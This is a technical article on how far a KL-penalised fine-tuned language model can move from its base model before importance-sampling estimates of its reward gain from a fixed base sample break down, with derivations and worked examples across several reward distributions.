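# How far a fine-tuned model can move from its base model before its reward gain can no longer be estimated from a fixed sample

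## Fine-tuning as reweighting of the base model's responses

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given text, and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the probabilities, usually so that the model's answers score higher on some measure of quality. Many fine-tuning methods also penalise the model for moving far from the base model it started as. In the ideal case, these methods multiply the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends only on the answer's score. Anyone with a sample of scored answers from the base model can then use those factors to estimate how well the fine-tuned model would score, without running it. This is called importance sampling, which estimates averages under one probability distribution from samples drawn from another. It works well while the two models are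 close, but as they move apart, a few answers carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable.

### Responses, rewards and outcomes

A user supplies a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning these methods come from, treats the model as a policy, which is a rule π(y | x) that assigns a probability to each response to a prompt. The base model, π0, is the model before fine-tuning. A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores a response. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two sources of reward: a second neural network that approximates human preferences and a program that scores responses by rule.

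Fine-tuning raises a score called the trained reward, but what people ultimately care about is usually a measured outcome, an independent and usually noisy judgement of quality such as a human rating or a patient's recovery. These judgements can be expensive. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer verifying a legal brief. Developers can't afford such judgements for every response used in training, so they optimise the trained reward as a cheaper substitute.

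### The penalised objective and its solution

For each prompt, the standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

Here E_π is the average over responses from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π0(y | x)) over the same responses, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when π and π0 are the same distribution and positive otherwise. The coefficient β is the penalty per nat, so a smaller β lets π move further from π0.

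The solution takes a few lines, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that it needs no calculus, only the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Define a candidate policy

π\*(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the sum of π0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π\*/π0) + β log Z. Substituting that for r in the objective, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) does, leaves

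β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = π\* and negative for every other policy, so π\* is the unique maximiser.

Statisticians call π\* an exponential tilt of π0. Physicists call the same form a Gibbs distribution, so π\* is also known as the Gibbs policy. Dymetman traces the form through control theory and older reinforcement learning and remarks that the literature on language models largely rediscovered it. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) lists its classical uses, including the simulation of rare events, where a statistician samples from a tilted distribution and reweights the samples back to the original. Evaluating a fine-tuned model from old responses reverses this procedure, since the responses come from the untilted π0 and are reweighted to match π\*.

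Real training only approximates this reweighting. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise surrogates for the objective above. Dandapanthula and colleagues present the exact tilt as a simplifying assumption.

### Tilt size, and why it needs a reward scale

When rewards run from 0 to 1, the tilt size δ = 1/β measures the strength of optimisation. The tilt multiplies each response's probability by exp(δ × reward) and then renormalises. This raises the odds of a response with reward 1 relative to a response with reward 0 by a factor of e^δ, which is about 2.7 at δ = 1 and 148 at δ = 5.

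The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the fine-tuned model, because Z absorbs it, and neither does multiplying both the rewards and β by ten. With β = 0.1, δ is 10 for a checker that returns 0 or 1, but 100 for a reward model whose scores run from −5 to 5. Theorists tend to fix the scale first, as *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) does by restricting rewards to the interval from 0 to 1. This works less well for a reward model with no natural upper limit, because a single response with an extremely high score can widen the range and inflate δ, even though the tilt among ordinary responses stays the same. The meaning of β also differs between papers. Tang and colleagues put β on the penalty, while Dandapanthula and colleagues multiply the reward by β, so a large β in their notation means strong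 optimisation.

The gain from fine-tuning is a difference of two expectations:

gain = E_π\*[r] − E_π0[r]

The gain in the trained reward cannot be negative. The base model has no KL penalty, so its value on the objective is E_π0[r]. The maximiser's value, after subtracting its penalty of β × KL, must be at least as high, so its gain in reward is at least β × KL. The gain in a measured outcome is defined the same way, but this bound does not apply to it, and it can be negative.

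An example close to one that Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose that 1% of the base model's responses are bad, and that an automated judge gives bad responses reward 1 and good ones 0, while experts rank them the other way round. On the base model's output, the judge is wrong about 1% of responses and looks fine. At δ = 4.6, half of the tilted model's responses are bad.

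### Two estimators from one sample

A fixed sample is a set of n responses that somebody drew once from the base model and scored, with no new draws from the fine-tuned model. The base model's half of the gain is then just the sample average. The other half needs importance weights. A response's weight is its probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the base model:

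w = π(y | x) / π0(y | x)

For the exponential tilt this equals exp(δr)/Z.

The plain estimator averages the products of weight and reward, (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ. It is unbiased because the π0 in the denominator of each weight cancels the probability with which the base model produced the response. The self-normalised estimator, Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ, divides by the total weight instead of by n. Its bias is small, of order 1/n, and any constant factor in the weights cancels, so for a single prompt the weights can be exp(δrᵢ) and Z isn't needed. *Generating DDPM-Based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (Mandal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed tilt of bounded data, no estimator of the tilted distribution has a smaller worst-case error than the self-normalised one as n grows. But the constants in the paper's error bounds grow exponentially with the tilt.

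Z differs from prompt to prompt, so pooling responses to many prompts and weighting them all by exp(δr) also shifts the mix of prompts towards those where high rewards are easier to get. Weighting by the ratio of the two models' actual probabilities avoids this, but that ratio is a product over every token (word or word fragment) in the response. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that tiny shifts per token then compound. A response of 500 tokens, each 1% more likely after fine-tuning, has a weight of about 145. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal tilt never gives a weight above e^δ, however long the response, but the ratio for a trained network has no such limit.

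### Effective sample size

The plain estimator has an exact variance, which Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, write out:

(E[w²r²] − (E[wr])²) / n

Both averages are over the base model's responses. Since r is at most 1, the variance is at most E[w²]/n. The weights always average 1, so E[w²] equals 1 when the two models assign the same probabilities and rises as the weights spread out.

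For the self-normalised estimator, Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the large-sample variance E[w²(r − m)²]/n, where m is the mean reward after fine-tuning. One weight in w² converts an average over the base model's responses into an average over the fine-tuned model's. If the remaining weight had nothing to do with (r − m)², the expression would split into E[w²] × V/n, where V is the variance of the reward among the fine-tuned model's responses. An average of k fresh responses from the fine-tuned model has variance V/k. Setting the two equal gives

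effective sample size = n / E[w²]

The effective sample size is the number of fresh responses that would give as precise an estimate as the n old ones. In Owen's example, a simulation of a software project that might overrun, 10,000 draws from a badly chosen distribution had an effective size of about 4.9, and a single draw held 43% of the weight.

That derivation relies on a strong assumption, that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being estimated. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) examine each of the approximations in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. One of their objections is that the final formula ignores the quantity being estimated, even though the same weights can work well for one quantity and be useless for another. The assumption is false for the trained reward, because the weight is a function of the reward, but it holds for the random error in a human rating, provided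 that raters err independently and equally on all responses.

A cruder bound holds without this assumption. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove that the self-normalised estimator's mean squared error is at most 4E[w²]/n for any quantity between −1 and 1. For rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes E[w²]/n, the reciprocal of the effective sample size.

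### Four responses, worked by hand

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible responses.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Weight at δ = 1 | New probability at δ = 1 | Weight at δ = 5 | New probability at δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.388 | 0.12 | 0.059 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.315 | 0.53 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.255 | 2.38 | 0.429 |
| D | 0.02 | 1 | 2.11 | 0.042 | 17.61 | 0.352 |

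At δ = 5 the four factors exp(5r) are 1, 4.48, 20.09 and 148.41. Their average under the base probabilities is Z = 0.50 + 1.34 + 3.62 + 2.97 = 8.43, and dividing each factor by Z gives the weights. The mean reward rises from 0.218 to 0.657. Since the log weight is δr − log Z, the KL divergence is δ × (new mean reward) − log Z = 3.29 − 2.13 = 1.16 nats. The mean squared weight is 0.007 + 0.085 + 1.022 + 6.202 = 7.32, and 85% of it comes from response D.

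| Quantity | δ = 1 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.071 | 0.439 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.04 | 1.16 |
| E[w²] | 1.08 | 7.32 |
| Effective sample size, n = 100 | 92.5 | 13.7 |
| Standard error of the gain, plain | 0.018 | 0.234 |
| Standard error of the gain, self-normalised (large-sample formula) | 0.011 | 0.079 |

The larger tilt has six times the gain but, with the plain estimator, thirteen times the standard error. Self-normalising reduces that error considerably, because a surplus or shortage of D in the sample shifts the numerator and denominator in the same direction. The approximation behind the effective sample size is shaky, but it is fairly accurate here. It implies a standard error of 0.081 for the new mean reward at δ = 5, compared with 0.086 from Owen's formula.

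### The value in the sample

All of these figures use the true E[w²], which requires the probability of every response, and nobody has that for real text. People instead estimate n/E[w²] from the sample's own weights, as (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². Agapiou and colleagues show that this estimate approaches n/E[w²] when n is large enough, but a sample can look large enough when it is not.

A sample of 100 draws contains two copies of response D on average, but it has a 13% chance of containing none. One such sample has 51 copies of A, 31 of B and 18 of C. Because it is missing D, the most important response, its measured effective sample size at δ = 5 is 38, nearly three times the true value of 13.7. The sample therefore looks more reliable than it is, even though its self-normalised estimate of the gain is 0.27 and the true gain is 0.44.

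Chatterjee and Diaconis give an extreme example. The base distribution is uniform over a million points, and the target puts just over half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A thousand draws from the base almost certainly miss the heavy point. Every weight in the sample is then the same, so the measured effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, while the true value is about 0.004. The measured value can never fall below 1, even when the estimator's variance is infinite, as Elvira and colleagues point out. In their simulations with a shifted normal distribution, it was always too optimistic, and more so as the shift grew. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a study of how to evaluate language models from logs, concludes that a high measured value does not establish coverage, the condition that the old model gives enough probability to the responses the new one favours.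 A high value is only weak evidence that an estimate is reliable, though a low one is usually a reason to distrust it.

### When the sample is fixed

Generating text takes little compute, so if the fine-tuned model already exists and the trained reward is the only concern, one can score a few thousand fresh responses from it instead of reweighting. For the trained reward, reweighting is useful mainly before training, because one scored sample from the base model gives a predicted gain for every value of β.

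Even when generating new text costs little, experts must still be paid to rate it, and real-world outcomes for past users or patients cannot be rerun. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs from a deployed health coach. It reweights only the coach's choices of tool and style at each turn, and the weights rarely became large, with a cap of 50 affecting at most 0.29% of them.

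Reweighting works less well over longer chains of decisions. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, weighted the records of 500 hospital cases by how likely a language model was to choose the treatments that clinicians had given. The effective sample size was 2.1, and one case had a weight of 317, compared with an average of 1. This result does not test the exponential tilt, because the records came from clinicians rather than a base model and no KL penalty kept the two policies close. But it does show how small the effective sample can become when no more data can be collected.

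With n fixed, the question is how large δ can be before the sample no longer determines the gain. Rewards between 0 and 1 guarantee only that E[w²] is at most e^δ. If E[w²] were close to that bound, a thousand responses would have an effective sample size below one by δ = 7. A theorem from causal inference suggests that, for one class of tilts, the effective sample size is about n/δ, which is more than 140 in the same case.

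## Exact calculations for different reward distributions

Schindl, Shen and Kennedy (2024) derive the n/δ figure for tilts of a treatment dose between 0 and 1 in *Incremental effects for continuous exposures*. A reward on the same scale can replace the dose, but whether the figure then holds for a language model depends on how rewards are distributed among the base model's responses to a single prompt. For several standard distributions, E[w²] and the KL divergence have exact formulas, and the effective sample size ranges from well above n/δ down to zero.

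### One function for both quantities

For a single prompt, let κ(δ) be the logarithm of the average of exp(δ × reward) over the base model's responses:

κ(δ) = log E_π0[exp(δr)]

This is log Z as a function of δ. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Z, although a sum over every possible text, depends only on the distribution of the rewards. Two base models that write entirely different responses therefore have the same κ if their rewards have the same distribution.

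The weight of a response is w = exp(δr − κ(δ)). Its square is exp(2δr − 2κ(δ)), and the average of exp(2δr) over the base model's responses is exp(κ(2δ)). Therefore

log E[w²] = κ(2δ) − 2κ(δ)

As in the example with four responses, the KL divergence is δ times the mean reward after fine-tuning, minus log Z. That mean is the derivative κ′(δ) = E_π0[r·exp(δr)] / E_π0[exp(δr)], so

KL = δκ′(δ) − κ(δ)

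In that example, κ(5) is 2.13 and κ(10) is 6.25. The first formula gives log E[w²] = 6.25 − 4.26 = 1.99, so E[w²] is about 7.3, which matches the value found by adding up the squared weights. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the coverage of the tilted model.

For small tilts, all the distributions give nearly the same answer. If the base rewards have mean m and standard deviation σ, κ(δ) is close to mδ + δ²σ²/2. Then log E[w²] is about δ²σ² and KL is about half that, so the effective sample size is about n·exp(−2KL). At larger tilts the answers differ because log E[w²] includes the term κ(2δ). The precision of an estimate at tilt δ therefore depends on the rewards that would dominate at tilt 2δ, which the fine-tuned model itself may rarely reach.

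### Uniform rewards

Suppose that the base model's rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any continuous reward takes this form if one replaces each score by its quantile, the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. Here

κ(δ) = log((e^δ − 1)/δ)

and, because e^(2δ) − 1 = (e^δ − 1)(e^δ + 1), the formula for E[w²] simplifies to

E[w²] = (δ/2) · (e^δ + 1)/(e^δ − 1) = (δ/2) · coth(δ/2)

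The coth factor is 1.31 at δ = 2 and 1.01 at δ = 5, so the effective sample size quickly approaches 2n/δ as δ grows.

At a distance t below the maximum reward, the fine-tuned model's density is about δ·exp(−δt), so most of its responses have rewards within about 1/δ of the maximum. About n/δ of the old responses fall in that range. The largest weight is about δ, far below the general limit of e^δ.

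At large δ, the KL divergence is close to log δ − 1. Substituting this into 2n/δ gives an effective sample size of about 0.74·n·exp(−KL). The exponent is half as large as for small tilts, so each further nat of KL divergence reduces the effective sample size by a much smaller factor.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N needs no training: it draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let u be the quantile of a response's reward. All N draws fall below u with probability u^N, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1), as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also states. A single draw has density 1, so N·u^(N−1) is the importance weight as well. Integrating its square from 0 to 1 gives

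E[w²] = N²/(2N − 1)

The log weight is log N + (N − 1)·log u, and the winner's log u averages −1/N. Hence

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives both values differently, by turning the rewards into exponential variables, and explains when they are exact and when they are only upper bounds. For large N, the effective sample size is about 2n/N and KL is about log N − 1. These match the values for a tilt of uniform rewards with δ = N because N(1 − t)^(N−1) is close to N·exp(−Nt) near the top. Randomising the number of draws changes little. For best-of-Poisson, which uses an average of μ + 1 draws, the density in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* implies an effective sample size of about 2n/(μ + 1).

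Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, so these formulas hold for any continuous reward distribution, but they fail when rewards can tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1. The true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

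They also prove that the error is at most 2N(N − 1)ε if every response has a different reward and no response has a probability above ε. For N = 100 and ε of one in 100 million, the bound is about 0.0002 nats. Long texts easily satisfy the probability condition. But a checker that returns only pass or fail gives many different texts the same reward, so the bound does not apply.

### Normal rewards

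For normally distributed rewards, the small-tilt approximation is exact at every tilt: κ(δ) = mδ + δ²σ²/2. So

E[w²] = exp(δ²σ²), KL = δ²σ²/2, effective sample size = n·exp(−2KL)

The tilt raises the mean reward by δσ², or σ√(2KL). Mroueh proves that no policy can gain more for the same KL when the rewards' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. But the tilt gains only slightly more than best-of-N and is far harder to evaluate from base responses. At a KL of 3.62 nats, the tilt gains 2.69 standard deviations and best-of-100 gains 2.51. With 10,000 base responses, the effective sample size is 7 for the tilt and 199 for best-of-100.

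The difference comes from responses that the sample almost certainly lacks. Multiplying a normal density by w² moves its centre up by 2δσ standard deviations, here 5.4. Only about one base response in 27 million scores that high, and only 0.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses do. A typical sample of 10,000 contains no such response, so its estimate can be closer to the truth than a variance based on E[w²] suggests. For this reason, general sampling theory uses a more lenient threshold of roughly exp(KL) responses, or 37 here.

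For stronger tilts, even the lenient threshold requires more samples than anyone could collect. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for standard normal rewards with β = 0.1 (so δσ = 10), a reasonably precise estimate of Z would take about 10^40 samples. By the formula above, even a relative standard error of 100% requires e^100, or about 10^43. The two figures presumably differ because the standards of precision differ.

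Samples of realistic size stop being large enough at a much smaller KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies exponential tilts to pools of 8,192 responses per prompt. If the scores in the exponent were exactly normal, the effective size of such a pool would fall to 1 at a KL divergence of 4.5 nats.

### Exponential upper tails

A slower-decaying tail makes the breakdown abrupt. Suppose that the probability of a reward above t is exp(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the tail decays. Then κ(δ) = −log(1 − δ/λ), and

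E[w²] = (1 − δ/λ)² / (1 − 2δ/λ)

This becomes infinite at δ = λ/2. The fine-tuned model is still well defined there. Its rewards are exponential with rate λ − δ, so their mean has only doubled. The KL divergence at that point is 1 − log 2, or 0.31 nats, which best-of-N reaches between N = 2 and N = 3.

The threshold of λ/2 applies to any distribution whose upper tail decays in this way, but the KL at the threshold depends on the bulk of the scores. Beyond δ = λ, Z is infinite, so the tilted distribution does not exist. With a heavier tail, such as a Pareto distribution's, Z is infinite for every positive δ.

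A real model has a maximum response length, so it has a finite number of possible responses and its E[w²] is always finite. But if the scores follow an exponential tail far beyond the range of the sample, E[w²] can be so large that being finite makes no practical difference.

### Pass/fail rewards

A program that runs tests on generated code or checks the answer to a maths problem often returns only 0 or 1. Let p be the share of the base model's responses that pass. After the tilt, the pass rate is

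q = p·e^δ / (1 − p + p·e^δ)

Every passing response has weight q/p and every failing response has weight (1 − q)/(1 − p), so

E[w²] = q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p)

This rises with q but never exceeds 1/p, so the effective sample size never falls below np. A fine-tuned model that always passes resembles the base model restricted to its passing responses, and the old sample contains about np of those. With a base pass rate of 20%, a sample of 10,000 is equivalent to at least 2,000 fresh responses, even as δ goes to infinity. KL also never exceeds log(1/p).

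For a given δ, the largest E[w²] that any reward distribution between 0 and 1 can produce is (1 + e^δ)²/(4e^δ), or about e^δ/4. A pass/fail reward reaches this maximum when its base pass rate p is 1/(1 + e^δ), which makes the tilted pass rate exactly one half. At δ = 7, this base pass rate is 0.09%, and a thousand responses have an effective sample size of 3.6.

### The same δ and the same KL compared

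With 10,000 responses and δ = 10, the n/δ rule predicts an effective sample size of 1,000. Among the exact values for four distributions with rewards between 0 and 1, the largest is more than 400 times the smallest.

| Rewards at δ = 10 | KL (nats) | E[w²] | Effective sample size, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, half of base responses pass | 0.69 | 2.0 | 5,000 |
| Uniform | 1.30 | 5.0 | 2,000 |
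| Density falling in a straight line to zero at reward 1 | 1.92 | 12.5 | 799 |
| Pass/fail, one base response in 1,000 passes | 6.43 | 915 | 11 |

In the third row, E[w²] grows like δ²/8, so the n/δ rule fails at large δ if the density falls to zero at the maximum reward. Effective sample sizes vary just as widely among distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. A normal distribution with the uniform distribution's standard deviation of 0.289 has an E[w²] of about 4,200 at δ = 10, which gives an effective sample size of 2.4, compared with 2,000 for the uniform distribution.

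KL is a better guide than δ, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Near 3.6 nats, the cases compare as follows.

| Case | Setting | KL (nats) | E[w²] | Effective sample size, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, base pass rate 2.7% | δ = 10.5 | 3.60 | 37 | 270 |
| Uniform | δ = 100 | 3.61 | 50 | 200 |
| Best-of-100, continuous rewards | N = 100 | 3.62 | 50 | 199 |
| Normal | δσ = 2.69 | 3.62 | 1,390 | 7 |
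| Exponential upper tail | δ = 0.846λ | 3.62 | infinite | 0 |

In the top three rows, the weights have a modest maximum of 37 for the pass/fail reward and 100 for both the uniform tilt and best-of-100. E[w²] equals the average weight among the fine-tuned model's own responses, so it can't exceed that maximum. The maximum is modest because the base model puts a reasonable share of its probability at or near the highest reward. The normal and exponential rewards in the bottom two rows have no highest value, and the weights grow without limit along an ever thinner tail.

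Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, also groups distributions by their tails. It has three classes: tails like the Pareto distribution's, bounded tails, and light tails such as the normal's. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses these classes to analyse best-of-N. They are too coarse to determine whether E[w²] is finite, because the normal and exponential distributions belong to the same class, yet E[w²] is finite at every tilt for the normal and infinite at tilts beyond λ/2 for the exponential.

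### Scores that reward models give to one prompt

The relevant evidence comes from studies that draw many responses to the same prompt. A histogram of scores across many prompts would be misleading here because it mixes easy prompts with hard ones.

Most of these studies find skewed scores, often with the longer tail on the left. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. They chose the prompts without looking at the rewards, and all four distributions had negative skewness, from −0.75 to −0.22. *AdaBoN* (2025), a study on dividing a sampling budget between prompts, reports strong left skew for the vast majority of prompts with one of its reward models, and less with two others. In *BEACON* (2025), a study on when to stop sampling, scores are roughly normal for some prompts and have low outliers for others.

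Low outliers do little harm to reweighting, since they get almost no weight. For small tilts, a skewness of γ changes log E[w²] from (δσ)² to about (δσ)² + γ(δσ)³, so left skew helps. At δσ = 0.5, a skewness of −0.5 lowers log E[w²] from 0.25 to 0.19. At larger tilts, the shape of the upper tail matters more than the skewness of the whole distribution.

The most direct evidence on the upper tail favours the normal case. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 continuations from each of two partial answers to a competition maths problem. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. A normal tail makes reweighting difficult because the effective sample size shrinks like exp(−δ²σ²), with σ taken from the tail. However, 5,000 draws from a normal distribution reach only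 about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and at 3.6 nats E[w²] depends on scores around 5.4 standard deviations up, which these data don't cover. The normal curve might continue that far or the scores might hit a ceiling, and the effective sample size would differ enormously between the two cases.

There is less evidence for exponential tails. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses from a 12-billion-parameter model to each of a set of maths problems, then tested how well standard distributions fit the scores of correct and incorrect responses separately. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, a normal distribution passed the test for 41% of the sets of correct responses and 9% of the sets of incorrect ones. A skewed normal distribution passed for 56% and 41%, respectively. The Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is exponential, passed for only 14% and 16%. These tests assess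 fit across the whole distribution, so they provide little evidence about the extreme upper tail.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined the tails more directly by using an optimisation method to search for high-scoring text, and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports long right tails, but its population is every possible one-token answer to a single question, each counted once. A base model would give most of those answers almost no probability.

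Many prompts seem to combine the pass/fail and normal cases. In *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), the scores of independently generated responses to a prompt formed two overlapping normal humps, a pattern that appeared with all three reward models tested. One possible explanation in the paper is that training on pairwise preferences pushes good and bad responses apart. Suppose that the upper hump contains a share p of the base responses and has standard deviation σ₁. Once the tilt is strong enough for that hump to dominate,

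effective sample size ≈ np · exp(−δ²σ₁²)

The effective sample size first falls to the number of responses in the upper hump, as with a pass/fail reward, and then falls further within that hump, as with normally distributed rewards. For example, when p = 0.2 and δσ₁ = 1, 10,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 740.

This assumes that the upper hump continues to dominate as the tilt increases, which is not guaranteed. For most of their reward models, Yano and colleagues found that correct responses scored higher on average but that the scores of incorrect ones varied more. If both groups are normal, a strong enough tilt gives the incorrect group more weight because its scores extend higher. Ignoring group sizes, the two groups have equal weight when δ is twice the difference in means divided by the difference in variances. Because E[w²] contains κ(2δ), high-scoring incorrect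 responses begin to dominate E[w²] at half that tilt. The fine-tuned model's responses would still be mostly correct at that point, but an estimate of its reward would already depend on a few rare incorrect ones.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales rewards to run from 0 to 1 and assumes that the share of responses within t of the top is t^a. Under this model the effective sample size eventually falls in proportion to 1/δ^a, so the n/δ rule corresponds to a = 1. The paper's estimates of a ranged widely across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. Its method takes the median prompt as its reference point, and the value it uses corresponds to a = 10, which gives a much steeper decline than n/δ. This value may be misleading because it depends on where the top of the scale is set. If no response comes near the assumed maximum, the estimate of a will be large whatever the true shape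 of the tail.

When prompts differ, a pooled sample is less reliable than it would be if all prompts were alike and the average KL were the same. Take normal rewards with δσ = 1 on half of the prompts and δσ = 3 on the other half. The average KL is 2.5 nats, which would give E[w²] = 148 if all prompts were alike. The actual average is about 4,050, almost all of it from the second half. A fixed β therefore makes estimates much less reliable on some prompts than on others, even when the total KL is moderate.

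### Quantile rewards in fine-tuning

Some recent methods avoid the unknown tail by changing the reward. Matrenok and colleagues train on quantile rewards. For each prompt, they sample and score reference responses from the base model. The reward of any other response is the share of reference responses that score no higher. This reward is uniformly distributed under the base model, so the uniform case gives Z exactly. They wanted to simplify training, since a known Z lets the model learn from single scored responses instead of pairs. In their coding test, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a common method that trains on pairs.

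Replacing rewards with their quantiles also makes the fine-tuned model much easier to evaluate from old responses. At β = 0.1, the top of the range described as useful, the ideal tilt of quantile rewards has a KL divergence of 1.3 nats, and n old responses give an effective sample size of n/5. At β = 0.01, the effective sample size is n/50. For a given β, every prompt has the same E[w²], so a few prompts with widely spread scores can't dominate a pooled estimate.

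These benefits depend on keeping the reward uniform. The method also allows further transformations of the quantile, and transforming it back to a normal distribution would bring back the factor exp(−δ²σ²). Ties also change the result. If the base model passes a pass/fail checker with probability p, a passing response has quantile 1 and a failing one has quantile 1 − p, so their rewards differ by p. The tilt then multiplies the odds of passing by exp(δp) instead of e^δ, a much smaller increase when passes are rare. Matrenok and colleagues therefore treat rewards with only a few possible values separately.

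A quantile also discards information about how far apart the scores are. If all responses to a prompt are about equally good, the tilt still moves the model by the full log δ − 1 nats, towards responses whose higher scores may be mostly noise in the reward model. Estimating quantiles also takes data, because only about n/δ of n reference responses fall in the top slice, where the fine-tuned model puts most of its probability. With 50 reference responses and β = 0.1, about five do.

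## Estimating the trained reward and estimating a measured outcome

With uniform rewards and δ = 100, 10,000 responses from the base model have an effective sample size of 200. But they can still be used to estimate the fine-tuned model's mean trained reward with a standard error of about 0.0005, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a noisy human rating of the same responses, the standard error can easily be 0.035, which is seventy times as large. The n/δ theorem covers quantities like the rating, and its proof does not work for the trained reward.

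### Why the n/δ bound needs noise

The n/δ figure rests on a lower bound on the error of any estimator, which Schindl and colleagues prove by comparing two hypothetical worlds. Doses have the same distribution in both, but in the second world people with a given dose have slightly better outcomes on average, and the difference is largest at the doses the tilt favours. This difference is too small to tell the worlds apart reliably from n observations. But the mean outcome after the tilt differs between them by order √(δ/n), so any estimator must be wrong by about that much in at least one world.

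This argument works only if outcomes vary among people who received the same dose, and the theorem assumes a minimum for that variance. If the outcome is the dose itself, it doesn't vary at a given dose, so there is nothing to shift and the two worlds are identical. In a language model the reward takes the place of the dose, so estimating the mean trained reward is this noise-free case.

Some uncertainty remains because a finite sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the base model produces each reward. Schindl and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest variance that any estimator can achieve in large samples without further assumptions. For a single prompt, replacing the outcome with the reward reduces this formula to Owen's variance for the self-normalised estimator, E[w²(r − m)²]/n, so no other estimator does better under those conditions.

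### Uniform rewards

Multiplying the base distribution by w² gives a tilt of size 2δ, scaled up by E[w²]. The mean reward at tilt δ is κ′(δ) and its variance is κ″(δ), so

E[w²(r − m)²] = E[w²] · [κ″(2δ) + (κ′(2δ) − κ′(δ))²]

For uniform rewards and large δ, E[w²] is about δ/2. The mean reward is about 1 − 1/δ at tilt δ and 1 − 1/(2δ) at tilt 2δ, so the squared difference is 1/(4δ²). The variance at tilt 2δ is also about 1/(4δ²). The product is 1/(4δ), which gives

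standard error of the mean trained reward ≈ 1/(2√(nδ))

This falls as δ grows. Now suppose that the measured outcome equals the reward plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. (In the previous section σ was the spread of the rewards; here it is only the noise.) The error adds σ²E[w²]/n to the variance, so

noise term ≈ σ√(δ/(2n))

This rises with δ. With n = 10,000, δ = 100 and σ = 0.5, the two formulas give the 0.0005 and 0.035 above.

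The weight depends only on a response's reward, so differences in quality between responses with the same reward add noise, just as careless rating does. This noise would remain even if the raters were perfectly consistent experts. Asking five experts about each response instead of one reduces only the noise that comes from their disagreement.

The standard error for the trained reward is small in absolute terms, but larger relative to the gap remaining between the mean reward and the maximum. At δ = 100 the mean reward is within 0.01 of the maximum, and the standard error is 5% of that gap. In general the ratio is ½√(δ/n), which grows with δ just as the theorem's error does. The old sample can also be compared with fresh responses from the fine-tuned model. Their rewards have a standard deviation of about 1/δ, so k fresh responses give a standard error of 1/(δ√k), and the old sample matches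 this when k = 4n/δ, or 400 here. Even for the trained reward, then, the number of fresh responses the old sample is worth falls in proportion to 1/δ. The absolute error falls only because the fine-tuned model's rewards bunch together near the maximum.

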